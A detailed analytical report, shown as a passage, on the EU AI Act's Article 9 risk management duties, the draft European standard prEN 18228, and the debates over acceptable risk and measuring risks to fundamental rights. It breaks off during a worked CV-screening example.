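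Suppose that after the essay software has been in use for a year, the company learns from its logs and from schools' reports that the software fails many students who write in a regional dialect. The company evaluates this as a new risk under Article 9 and decides whether to change the software. It may also have to report a serious incident. The Act's definition covers deaths, serious damage to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can qualify. The company generally has to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, then investigate and correct the problem.

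All of this depends on someone noticing, and one school may have too few students who write in the dialect for anyone there to see a pattern. The company could look for one by comparing scores across schools, but only if it planned to collect the data. Monitoring therefore depends on how well the company has identified the risks beforehand.

Authorities can check much of this process through documents. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act into specific checks and divides risk management into nine tasks, each with its own check. Four of the tasks concern the period after release: planning the monitoring, analysing the data, correcting problems and reporting incidents. Eight of the nine checks examine procedures and records, and only the analysis of monitoring data tests how the system behaves. The mapping includes other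 tests under accuracy and fairness, but a provider could do well on most of the risk management checks by keeping orderly files, even if its risk estimates were poor.

### What "acceptable" means

Article 9 doesn't define acceptable risk. Schuett borrows from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines it as the level of risk that people accept in a given context based on society's current values. He would have providers weigh the system's benefits against its risks and generally treat a risk as acceptable if the benefits clearly outweigh it. But a provider can't rely only on its own risk appetite, because the law exists to protect other people's health, safety and rights.

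Schuett admits that this leaves providers "to their own devices". The weighing involves uncertain facts and difficult value judgements, and AI ethicists haven't agreed on thresholds, such as how fair is fair enough. He says further guidance is urgently needed.

Alongside the acceptability test, the 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) focus on this rule in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*. A provider can almost always take one more precaution, so it wouldn't know when it could stop.

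They support this objection with the history of medical device regulation. EU law already required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, and under the international standard for medical device risk management, this requirement allowed some consideration of cost. The Commission objected in 2010, and a later European version of the standard ruled out economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices then reported uncertainty about where manufacturers should stop reducing risks, and some consultants told manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document. The strict rule seems to have encouraged at least some companies to hide their trade-offs.

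Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected companies to fall back on the "state of the art", which in the medical device sector means something close to good industry practice. They doubt this is a principled limit, since competition can change what companies consider good practice. They cite Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept as it tried to keep up with OpenAI.

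They prefer a standard of reasonableness, based on the law of negligence. A provider would consider the likelihood and severity of harm, the cost of a precaution, and how much the precaution would reduce the system's usefulness. A speed limit of 5 km per hour would prevent accidents, for example, but it would make cars much less useful. They suggest weighting these factors unequally, using a test from safety law known as "as low as reasonably practicable", which generally excuses a company from a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Even after every feasible precaution, a system could still be unacceptable if the remaining risk were too high for its benefit.

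A company has a financial interest in finding precautions unreasonable, so Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators to guide these judgements and affected people to contribute to them. Without those checks, companies would mainly use the standard to justify decisions they wanted to make anyway.

The final law is a compromise between the proposals of the EU institutions:

- The duty to reduce risks "as far as possible" became a duty to do so as far as "technically feasible", which was the European Parliament's wording.
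- The acceptability test now covers the "relevant" residual risk from each hazard, where the 2021 proposal covered "any" such risk.
- Paragraph 3 limits the process to risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce, as the Council had proposed.
- Parliament's phrase "reasonably judged to be acceptable" is missing, as is its proposal to weigh measures against the system's benefits.
- The separate duty to tell users about the residual risks is also gone from Article 9, although Article 13 still requires information about foreseeable risks.

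It is still unclear whether the essay company may take cost into account. "Technically feasible" does not mention cost, so a literal reading would require the company to make every design improvement it could, whatever the price. The company could reply that paragraph 3 covers only risks it can reasonably reduce and that paragraph 4 refers to an "appropriate balance" between measures. That is a good argument, because a rule with no limit would be unworkable, but it relies on hints in neighbouring paragraphs.

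Neither interpretation deals well with benefits and harms that fall on different people, either. The essay software saves schools money and teachers time, while the harm from a wrong score falls on one student. A provider that adds up the benefits and harms could conclude that the risk is acceptable because the benefits are larger. Under the Charter's proportionality test, however, benefits to others can't justify violating the essence of a right. Anti-discrimination law also continues to apply even if the provider judges the risk acceptable.

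### No set method and no duty to consult

Article 9 doesn't specify how to find hazards, estimate their probability or compare different kinds of harm, so providers must choose their own methods. Schuett mentions general techniques such as scenario analysis and Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link the probabilities of related events. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) reviewed methods designed for AI and found that many were theoretical or specific to one field and lacked broad empirical validation. A provider can therefore follow a published method carefully and still not know whether it identifies the important risks.

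Some researchers have turned Article 9 into questions for providers. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), for example, includes a question about which fundamental rights a system is most likely to affect. The questions make the duty easier to follow, but as with ALTAI, the provider still has to decide which answers are good enough.

One reason to leave the method open is that Article 9 applies to border control and credit scoring as well as exam software, and a single formula would probably fit most of them badly. Another is that the legislators expected harmonised standards to add detail. But a standard can't fully replace a decision by legislators about how much harm people should have to accept.

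Article 9 also places no binding duty on providers to consult the people a system affects. Parliament wanted providers to involve "experts and external stakeholders" when relevant. The final Act keeps this wording only in Recital 65 of its preamble, which can help courts interpret the law but doesn't create a duty by itself. The essay company could therefore decide that a certain rate of wrong scores was acceptable without speaking to any students or parents. This gap is significant because the company can't estimate well how severe a wrong score is unless it knows what the score leads to.

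Schuett had also suggested rules on how companies organise risk management, a duty to evaluate whether it works, and a clear statement that it covers harm to groups and society. Article 17 now partly addresses the first suggestion by requiring companies to assign responsibilities. Article 9 requires regular review, but not an internal audit of whether the process reduces risk.

### Merging with product-safety procedures

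Companies that make regulated products often already have a risk management process, and the AI Act doesn't require them to build a second one. Article 8(2) lets them include the Act's testing, reporting and documentation in the procedures they already follow under the product laws in Section A of Annex I. Article 9(10) lets any provider with risk management duties under other EU laws combine them with the duties in Article 9. The 2021 proposal had such a rule only for banks and other credit institutions.

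A company that makes software for finding possible tumours in lung scans, for example, already keeps a risk file under medical device law that covers missed tumours and false alarms. It can add to the same file for the AI Act. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus lists the AI-specific risks: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency. The company might check whether the software misses more tumours in women because most of its training scans came from men. It would add the result to the file, set a threshold for the difference and monitor it after release. If the device needs a notified body, that body can then assess compliance with both laws in one procedure.

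The two laws don't match exactly. Medical device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. It therefore doesn't require a manufacturer to make an electrosurgical tool safer by reducing its power until it no longer works properly, an example from Fraser and Bello y Villarino. Article 9 doesn't state this limit, although an authority would be unlikely to demand a useless device. The company also has to record a lower detection rate for women as possible discrimination as well as a health risk, and its existing severity scale may not cover discrimination.

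Incident reporting is split in a similar way. Makers of medical devices report injuries under medical device law and use the AI Act's procedure only for breaches of fundamental rights. This avoids duplicate reports, but the company must decide which kind of incident occurred, and it could be both if the software missed a tumour because of bias.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed for providers

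The Digital Omnibus left Article 9 unchanged but amended some related rules. The largest change for makers of regulated products is the new Article 2(13), which allows limits on the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a product law in Section A of Annex I protects people at least as well. The Commission, not manufacturers, must specify the systems, duties and conditions by 2 August 2027, and the limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. The rule covers only systems that are high-risk because of a product, so it doesn't help the company that scores essays.

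It could spare the maker of the tumour software some duplicate work, since medical device law already requires thorough risk management. Deciding what counts as equivalent will be difficult, because a product law may protect patients' health well but require little analysis of discrimination. If the Commission compared only the safety rules, it could remove a duty that the product law does not adequately replace.

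Machinery now follows its own law, and the requirements the Commission adds to it must reflect the AI Act's provisions on risk management, quality management, monitoring and incident reports. Until there are AI standards specifically for machinery, manufacturers can rely on the standards for the AI Act. The Omnibus describes the new rules as "health and safety requirements", but also requires protection consistent with the AI Act. It is therefore uncertain how much manufacturers will have to do about fundamental rights, for example if a safety sensor detects people with darker skin less reliably.

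The Commission also has to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how companies can combine the AI Act's risk and quality management with their existing procedures. Its guidance on post-market monitoring is due by 2 September 2027. The Act originally required a binding template for the monitoring plan, but the Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template so that companies can adapt their plans to their own organisation. Authorities may find it harder to compare plans as a result. The timing is also tight, because the duties for Annex III systems start only three months after the guidance is due, and the plan is part of the technical documentation providers need before release.

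The Omnibus extended several concessions to smaller firms. Previously, only microenterprises could comply with parts of the quality management system in a simplified way. Now all small and medium-sized enterprises can, unless they have partner or linked companies. The Commission must issue guidelines on which parts they may simplify. Small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the small and medium-sized category, don't get this option, but their quality management need only be proportionate to their size, and they can use a simplified form for technical documentation.

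None of these concessions exempts a small firm from Article 9. If the essay company has ten employees, it still has to identify, estimate, reduce and monitor risks, and it may have nobody who has done this before. Holding small firms to these duties seems right in principle, because a wrong score does the same damage whatever the size of the company. But it also makes them more dependent on the harmonised standard, since they are the least able to develop their own method.

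## The draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228

A small firm that needs a method for Article 9 will probably get it from prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management*. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, wrote this draft standard and put it out for comment in May 2026. The prefix "prEN" means it is not yet a European Standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. The full 71-page draft is for sale, but its contents list, introduction, scope and many of its definitions are free to read in the iTeh Standards catalogue. These parts show how the committee organised the procedure and which concepts it relies on.

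### A procedure for Article 9

The company that sells essay-scoring software would start with its managers. Clause 4 of the draft covers their responsibilities, staff competence and a policy for setting risk acceptability criteria, the rules for deciding whether the company may accept a remaining risk. The company then sets the criteria, using one process for individual risks and another for the overall risk. These steps come before the risk analysis, which makes it harder to choose a limit that the software already meets. The draft also provides for updating the criteria, which makes sense when new evidence appears but could also let a company relax a limit it has missed.

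The company also writes a risk management plan and keeps a risk management file, which contains the records that the process produces. An authority investigating a complaint about the software would probably ask for this file first.

The risk analysis in clause 6 begins with the system's intended purpose, its foreseeable misuse and any of its characteristics that relate to risk. The company uses these to identify hazards and the ways they could cause harm, and then estimates each risk. It evaluates the risks under clause 7 by comparing its estimates with its criteria.

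Clause 8 covers testing. The company writes a test plan, monitors its tests and reports on them, and may test in real-world conditions. The plan goes into the file, so an inspector can compare the planned tests with those the company ran.

Clause 9 contains a hierarchy of risk controls, as Article 9 of the AI Act does. The company applies the hierarchy, verifies its measures, evaluates the remaining risk and checks that its risk control is complete. It then evaluates the overall residual risk and reviews its risk management (clauses 10 and 11). Under clause 12, the company collects information before and after release, reviews it and acts on it.

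### The medical device model

The draft's introduction refers to "established principles of product-safety-focused risk management". The draft's closest model is ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It takes its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971, and the main headings of the two documents follow almost the same order.

| Step in prEN 18228 | Related paragraphs of Article 9 | Counterpart in ISO 14971 (2019) |
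|---|---|---|
| Clause 4: responsibilities, criteria, plan and file | 1, 2 and 5 | Clause 4, where the criteria are part of the plan |
| Clause 6: risk analysis | 2(a) and 2(b) | Clause 5 |
| Clause 7: risk evaluation | 2(b) | Clause 6 |
| Clause 8: testing | 6 to 8 | No separate clause |
| Clause 9: risk control | 2(d) and 5 | Clause 7 |
| Clause 10: overall residual risk | 5 | Clause 8 |
| Clause 11: review | 2 | Clause 9 |
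| Clause 12: pre-market and post-market activities | 2(c) | Clause 10, on production and post-production |

The committee added a clause on testing, a longer treatment of acceptability criteria and an annex on fundamental rights. It also left out two of the headings in ISO 14971.

The draft has no heading for benefit-risk analysis. ISO 14971 allows a medical device manufacturer to accept a risk that exceeds its criteria if further reduction is not practicable and the benefits outweigh the risk. For example, a defibrillator may burn a patient's skin, but the same patient would probably die without it. This reasoning works less well for essay software, where the school gets the benefit and a student suffers the harm, which is a good reason to leave benefit-risk analysis out.

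There is also no heading for new risks that the control measures create, such as the café owner's slippery ramp. The committee may have covered these under another heading. The rule is worth keeping, because retraining software to score one group of students more accurately can make it less accurate for another.

### From hazard to harm

Annex B of the draft explains how hazard, risk scenario, hazardous situation and harm relate to each other. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. The heading of section B.2 puts the risk scenario between the hazard and the hazardous situation. ISO 14971 has a "sequence of events" in that position, so a risk scenario is presumably the course of events that leads from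 a hazard to a hazardous situation.

Suppose the essay software has learned to treat a regional dialect as bad grammar:

- **Hazard:** the software gives lower scores to essays in dialect.
- **Risk scenario:** a school uses the software for final exams, and its teachers accept the scores without rereading the essays.
- **Hazardous situation:** a student who writes in dialect hands in her exam.
- **Harm:** she fails a course that she should have passed, which interferes with her right to equal treatment.

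The company could intervene at several points in the chain by retraining the software, telling schools to reread every failed essay, or designing an appeal process that corrects a wrong score before it affects the student's future. The chain makes the probability of harm easier to estimate, because the company can estimate separately how often students end up in the hazardous situation and how often that situation leads to harm. According to a note in the draft, the probability of harm includes both exposure to the hazardous situation and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm.

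For some rights, though, the last two links are the same event. A person can stand next to a hot stove without getting burned, but the draft defines interference with a right as an impairment of the protection it provides, whether or not any damage follows. One of its examples is accessing someone's personal information without consent. Exam software that films students at home through their webcams, for example, interferes with their privacy as soon as it starts filming. The probability of harm is therefore 100 percent for every student, and the company only has to judge the severity.

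The draft also defines vulnerable groups broadly, including people under 18, people whose livelihood depends on an AI system's decisions, and people in temporary difficulty, for example after losing a job. A company that followed this definition would have trouble claiming that its welfare or credit software did not affect vulnerable people.

### Why existing international standards did not fit

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC already had standards on risk and AI. ISO 31000 is a guide to risk management for any organisation. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risks specific to AI. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a European standard in February 2024, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024). ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and responsibilities through which an organisation controls its use of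 AI.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, explains that these were not enough because international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the individuals whom AI could harm. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. If the essay company's objective is profit, unfairly failing a student who never complains hardly counts as a risk. ISO 31000 also lists insurance among the ways to treat a risk, which would protect the company from the cost of a lawsuit but leave the student with a failing grade.

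The researchers also wanted standards to focus on products and to contain requirements, because a document with only guidance and recommendations can't support a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance, so its form is unsuitable as well as its purpose.

ISO/IEC 42001 was a stronger candidate. It contains requirements, including one to assess an AI system's consequences for individuals and societies, and the JRC researchers considered some of its clauses relevant. The European Commission assessed the standard for the Act's quality management duty and told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had found it unsuitable because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system.

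JTC 21 could still have written a new risk standard with ISO and IEC. It declined because of the specific European context, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024). As a result, companies that sell worldwide may need one process for customers who expect the international standards and another for the AI Act. They can reuse some of the work, however. The JRC's *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, an earlier review of the standards that JTC 21 was considering, found that the international ones already partly covered the Act's requirements.

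### Objective criteria, but no acceptable level

The draft requires a provider to set objective criteria for deciding which risks to accept, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The scope section of ISO 14971 has the same rule for manufacturers, in almost identical words.

Suppose one essay-grading company accepts a gap of two percentage points between the error rates for different groups of students, and a competitor accepts ten. Both could have a written policy, a measurable criterion and a complete file. The word "objective" affects how a company states its limit and supports it with evidence, but doesn't make the limit strict. Annex D of the draft deals with objective evidence for the criteria. An essay-grading company might collect data on how often experienced teachers disagree about a grade. That would help it set a realistic limit, but someone would still have to decide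 whether software should be allowed to be as inconsistent as teachers.

According to the introduction, providers should take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the draft defines as generally accepted good practice. The draft takes its definition of acceptable risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which refers to the current values of society. Neither definition gives the essay company a numerical threshold. Competition can also change what counts as good practice, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino warned.

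Medical device manufacturers follow the same open rule, but they have more help applying it. They can consult standards for particular kinds of device and results from clinical studies, and a notified body checks the judgement of makers of riskier devices. The essay company has no comparable data, and the Act lets it assess itself.

Consultation could provide an outside check. The draft defines consultation as seeking views before making a decision, and a note describes it as useful when a provider sets its criteria and evaluates risks. The draft also defines "proxies", such as charities and advocacy groups, that represent people the system is likely to affect. The essay company could ask a parents' association or a disability organisation what error rate they would consider tolerable. The draft goes beyond Article 9 here, but it only describes consultation as useful and does not require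 it.

The committee had good reasons not to set a level. One rule would not suit every use, as with Article 9 itself, and technical experts have a weak claim to decide how much unfairness a society should tolerate. But without a set level, the provider makes that decision, and it has an even weaker claim to do so.

The missing level could also cause difficulty when the Commission reviews the final standard. The Commission's checklist for such reviews requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and to regulate the design and properties of products, not the competence or resources of companies. Most of the draft's headings concern what the company does, and one is "Competence of personnel". However, the checklist fits Article 9 poorly, because Article 9 itself requires a process. The JRC researchers took a more suitable approach, asking for clear requirements on the process and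 the outcomes it must achieve without expecting the standard to prescribe measures for every AI system. The draft's scope describes a process in detail but leaves the most important outcome, an acceptable level of risk, to the provider.

### Can a risk formula handle rights?

Like the Act, the draft defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. Some legal scholars doubt that this works for fundamental rights, arguing that quantifying the value of a right may be a contradiction in terms. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, trace this objection to several earlier papers, including Yeung and Bygrave (2022) and Malgieri and Santos (2025). Yeung and Bygrave see rights as moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do. If that is correct, a provider can't make up for violating one student's rights by treating the next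 99 students well.

The objection applies more to a single risk score than to other kinds of grading. Malgieri and Santos propose ways to assess how severe an interference with a right is, using objective factors, the real effects and the perceptions of the people affected. They also point out that the EU's Court of Justice already considers how serious an interference is when it decides whether a limit on a right is proportionate.

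Gasiola and colleagues argue that rights and risk measurement are compatible if the method is right. They begin with the most obvious method, expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = P(E₁) × s(E₁) + P(E₂) × s(E₂) + …

Here, each E is a possible harm, P is its probability and s is its severity. One weakness of the formula is that a catastrophic harm can get a low score if it is sufficiently unlikely. The formula also needs a unit of severity, which is usually money. Courts do sometimes put a price on a right. For example, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. But freedom of expression has no obvious price, and the Commission concluded in its own impact assessment for the AI Act that it couldn't quantify effects on fundamental rights,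 at least not in money.

Gasiola and colleagues therefore propose a severity-first approach. An assessor rates a harm's severity on a rough scale, such as low, medium, high and very high, and estimates its probability only if the severity passes a threshold. They argue that the Act already follows this order. For example, it bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, with some exceptions, however low the probability of harm in a particular case. Providers could probably use such a scale under prEN 18228, since severity need not be a number, according to a note in the draft.

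This answers the complaint about units, and it prevents a low probability from hiding a serious harm at the start of the assessment. But most of the evidence for it concerns how legislators decided which systems to ban or regulate, which doesn't show that Article 9 requires a provider to assess its own system in this order. Assessing severity first can also miss small harms that affect many people. If the essay software takes a few points from every student who writes in dialect, a company could rate each loss as minor and never count how many students it affects. Gasiola and colleagues recognise that small harms can accumulate, and give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly.

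They also warn about "risk hacking", in which a provider picks whichever interpretation of risk makes its system look safest. There are several ways to do this with probability:

- **The choice of event:** If one essay in 10,000 gets a seriously wrong score, the risk per essay looks negligible. But a company that scores 200,000 essays a year should expect about 20 such scores.
- **The amount of data:** A company that tests 100 dialect essays and finds no serious errors could report a probability of zero. The same result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. A company that estimates probability only from observed errors has a reason to test less.
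- **The treatment of uncertainty:** A cautious company would use the upper end of its estimate, whereas one that wanted to avoid costly measures would use the lower end.

Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would make this kind of selection more visible. They are mainly concerned with providers that try to keep their systems out of the high-risk category, but the warning also applies to Article 9. The severity-first approach doesn't remove the problem, because a provider could rate the severity too low and avoid estimating the probability. The draft standard requires providers to record their criteria and test plan, which should make risk hacking easier to detect, but only if an authority reads those records critically.

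The Charter's proportionality test is a competing way to decide. For the exam software that films students at home, a risk assessor might estimate how likely the recordings are to leak and how much damage a leak would do. Someone applying the proportionality test would also consider whether the filming is necessary. The filming might be unnecessary if the school could hold the exam in a classroom, however well the company protects the recordings.

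Gasiola and colleagues use some of this reasoning in their approach. They weigh a system's risks against its purpose and hold that harm to the core of a right always outweighs the purpose. But they accept that a very low probability of harm may still move a system into a lower risk category, an exception the Charter does not make for the essence of a right.

The proportionality test also has practical disadvantages for a provider. Whether filming is necessary depends on the school, but the provider sells the same software to schools that have a milder option and to those that may not, such as a distance-learning university with students on three continents. The test also gives little help in deciding how many scoring errors are too many. A sensible compromise would be to apply the test to the effects of a system's normal operation, such as filming, and to estimate the probability and severity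 of its failures, such as wrong scores.

The draft brings a legal distinction between absolute and qualified rights into a product-safety method. Nobody may limit an absolute right under any circumstances, while qualified rights allow interference under certain conditions. This distinction doesn't fit the method easily, because a provider can rarely reduce the probability of a failure to zero. Even for an absolute right, the provider would have to decide how unlikely an interference must be before it releases the system.

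The draft also distinguishes "privately enforceable" rights, which private organisations have a greater legal responsibility to protect, from rights that only states must protect. Article 9 does not make this distinction, so a company that left a right out of its analysis because only states must protect it would risk breaching the Act.

Annex C, about five pages long, gives further information on fundamental rights. Its headings cover differences in how the law protects rights and how to set criteria for acceptable interference with them. The annex is informative, so it contains no binding requirements. No published account of its contents has been found, so the public can't yet see how the committee would want a company to decide which interferences are acceptable.

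### Who writes the standard

Working Group 2 of JTC 21 is responsible for the draft. National standards bodies appoint the experts on the committee, and Small Business Standards, an association that represents smaller firms, leads the working group. Seven Commission officials have registered as non-voting observers to explain the law and comment on drafts.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Observatory had asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, but the Commission replied that it did not hold them. The Observatory argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public had a right to know who was writing rules that affect fundamental rights. It wanted the minutes and the experts' employers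 made public, and consultants to name their clients.

When the European Ombudsman opened her inquiry, she observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The draft's treatment of acceptable risk supports her observation, because even letting providers set the acceptable level is a choice about how well the law protects people.

Trade unions have made a milder criticism. ETUC (2025) accepted that technical standard-setting is mainly "for business and by business", but argued that other groups must be able to take part when the subject calls for it. Official rules give some of these groups a place, and the EU funds four organisations to represent smaller firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standard-setting. The consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and ETUC leads a task group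 on inclusiveness. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, also participates, as do the children's rights group 5Rights and Algorithm Audit.

Organisations with a seat on a committee can still have little influence. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission acknowledged that the four organisations still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part, and a lack of awareness and skills in standardisation. The Commission pays each of them between €366,000 and €1.65 million a year, but this money has to cover standards in every field, not only AI.

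The Commission defended industry's role, arguing that writing the standards takes technical expertise and that companies are their main users. It refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a strong argument for letting companies help write the clause on testing, but it is less persuasive for the annex on fundamental rights, where the committee needs people who know the law or represent those affected.

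The Commission also cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. If accurate, this weakens the claim that industry dominates. But the results are on an internal platform, and the summary doesn't show how many of the independents are consultants with corporate clients, which was one of the complainant's concerns.

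CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more than usual to inform the public. They pointed to a website, a LinkedIn group and ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. They also pointed to the public enquiry, in which anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national standards body. However, their rules keep working documents internal, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who provided information outside the official minutes without that person's consent. Outsiders can therefore object to a limit or definition in the published draft, but they can't find out who proposed it or which alternatives the group rejected.

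The legal dispute is about when the public gains a right of access to a standard. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in the *Public.Resource.Org* case that the public must have access to certain harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that this doesn't apply to drafts, which have no legal effect until the Official Journal cites them, and that releasing preparatory documents would damage the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from the European Ombudsman of April 2026, notes that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require the release of agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

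The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she announced that she had asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. Her request comes late for prEN 18228, since most of it is already written.

### A late timetable

In February 2025 Commission officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. As delays continued, the Commission pressed for faster delivery, and CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the standards bodies introduced measures to speed up the work. JTC 21 finished a version of prEN 18228 in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, according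 to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026).

The enquiry began on 7 May 2026. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, national standards bodies normally have 12 weeks in an enquiry to vote on a draft and submit comments. The Finnish standards body, SFS, took comments from 10 May to 9 July, as its *prEN 18228* (2026) shows. Its German counterpart, DIN, published a bilingual edition only in September and took comments on it until 11 November. No result of the vote had appeared by early December 2026. The catalogue forecasts publication on 30 March 2027.

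EN 18286, the standard for the quality management system in Article 17, is further ahead. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had published the reference to it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A provider that follows EN 18286 can therefore rely on a presumption of conformity for the legal requirements the standard covers, but there is still no harmonised standard for the risk management that the quality management system must include.

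EN 18286 also gives some idea of how long prEN 18228 may take. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* shows that the enquiry on that standard started on 30 October 2025, almost a year before the Official Journal cited it. At the same pace, the Official Journal would cite the risk management standard in late April 2027, about seven months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. That would give a small company little time to set up a process, test its software and correct any problems. A negative vote or an unfavourable review by the Commission would shorten that time further. The draft also depends on another unfinished standard, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

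The duties will apply even if the standard is late. The Commission had proposed that providers comply only once the necessary standards and support tools were available, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), but the final Digital Omnibus set fixed dates. If the standards fall short, the Commission can replace them with its own "common specifications". In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, although it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. In October it proposed reforming the whole standardisation system to make it faster and give smaller companies a larger role, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The EU's legislators would have to pass that reform first, so it is unlikely to help with prEN 18228.

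## A CV-screening tool taken through the process

Article 9 and the draft standard leave the most difficult choices to the provider. An invented example shows how much those choices matter. A company sells software that scores CVs, and a supermarket chain uses it to screen 20,000 applicants a year for shift manager jobs, 12,000 of them men and 8,000 women. In this example, the men and women are equally qualified on average. A real provider couldn't know this, but it keeps the arithmetic simple, because any gap between the two groups' results then comes from the tool.

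### Purpose, misuse and hazards

The company first writes down the tool's intended purpose, which is to rank applications for shift manager jobs so that recruiters can decide whom to interview. The tool profiles applicants, so the Article 6(3) exemption from the high-risk duties doesn't apply.

The most obvious misuse is recruiters rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their CVs. Reading 20,000 CVs for three minutes each would take 1,000 hours, and the chain probably bought the tool to avoid that work. If the company assumed that recruiters read every CV, it would be assessing a use that rarely happens. The chain might also use the tool to hire delivery drivers, a job the company never tested it for, or reuse old scores to decide on promotions. Applicants could hide keywords in white text to raise their scores.

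The company then lists hazards, the harm each could cause and the Charter rights at stake. Its list might begin like this:

| Hazard | Harm | Charter rights |
|---|---|---|
| The tool gives lower scores to CVs that are typical of women | Qualified women miss the shortlist | Non-discrimination, equality between women and men |
| It deducts points for gaps in employment | Parents and people who have been ill miss the shortlist | Non-discrimination, integration of people with disabilities |
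| It extracts the wrong information from foreign diplomas | Immigrants get scores unrelated to their ability | Non-discrimination, the right to engage in work |
| It infers health or religion from the text | The employer acts on something the applicant never chose to disclose | Private life, protection of personal data |

The first hazard alone is enough to show where the difficulties lie.

### Estimating the risk

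Suppose the tool shortlists 12 percent of the men and 9 percent of the women, or 1,440 men and 720 women a year. At the men's rate, it would shortlist 960 women, so the lower rate leaves out 240.

Even this figure depends on how many people the chain can interview. If it can interview only 2,160, equal treatment would mean shortlisting men and women at the same rate, 10.8 percent. That would be 864 women, and the loss would be 144. The chain could defend either estimate of the loss, but suppose it uses the higher one because it is more cautious.

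The probability is harder to determine because it depends on which event the company chooses. Suppose the company uses a common kind of grid with five levels of probability (below 1 percent, up to 10, up to 50, up to 90, and above 90) and five levels of severity. It multiplies the two levels and treats scores up to 6 as low, 7 to 12 as medium, and above 12 as high. It rates the loss of a shortlist place as severity 3.

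| Event | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A particular woman loses a place | 3 percent | 2 × 3 = 6, low |
| At least one of 40 women who apply for the same vacancy loses a place | About 70 percent | 4 × 3 = 12, medium |
| At least one of the 8,000 women who apply in a year loses a place | Almost 100 percent | 5 × 3 = 15, high |

All three rows describe the same tool and the same 240 women, though the second and third assume that the losses are independent. The company could choose whichever row suits it without falsifying anything, which is the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warned about. The row for a particular woman even seems like the natural choice, since rights belong to individuals.

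The company has just as much freedom in rating severity. If the chain hires one in five of the people it shortlists, 240 lost shortlist places amount to about 48 lost jobs. The company could present the harm as 240 missed interviews, which sounds mild, or as 48 lost jobs, which sounds serious but affects fewer people. It would do better to record the expected number of people and the consequences for each in its file, next to any score from the grid, so that an inspector could see what the score represents.

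### Testing for a gap

Before release, the company has to estimate the shortlisting rates from a test. Suppose it runs the tool on the CVs of 600 men and 400 women, and the tool shortlists 72 of the men and 36 of the women. Those are again 12 and 9 percent, a gap of 3 percentage points. A standard formula gives the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true gaps that are reasonably compatible with the result:

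gap ± 1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/600 + w(1 − w)/400)

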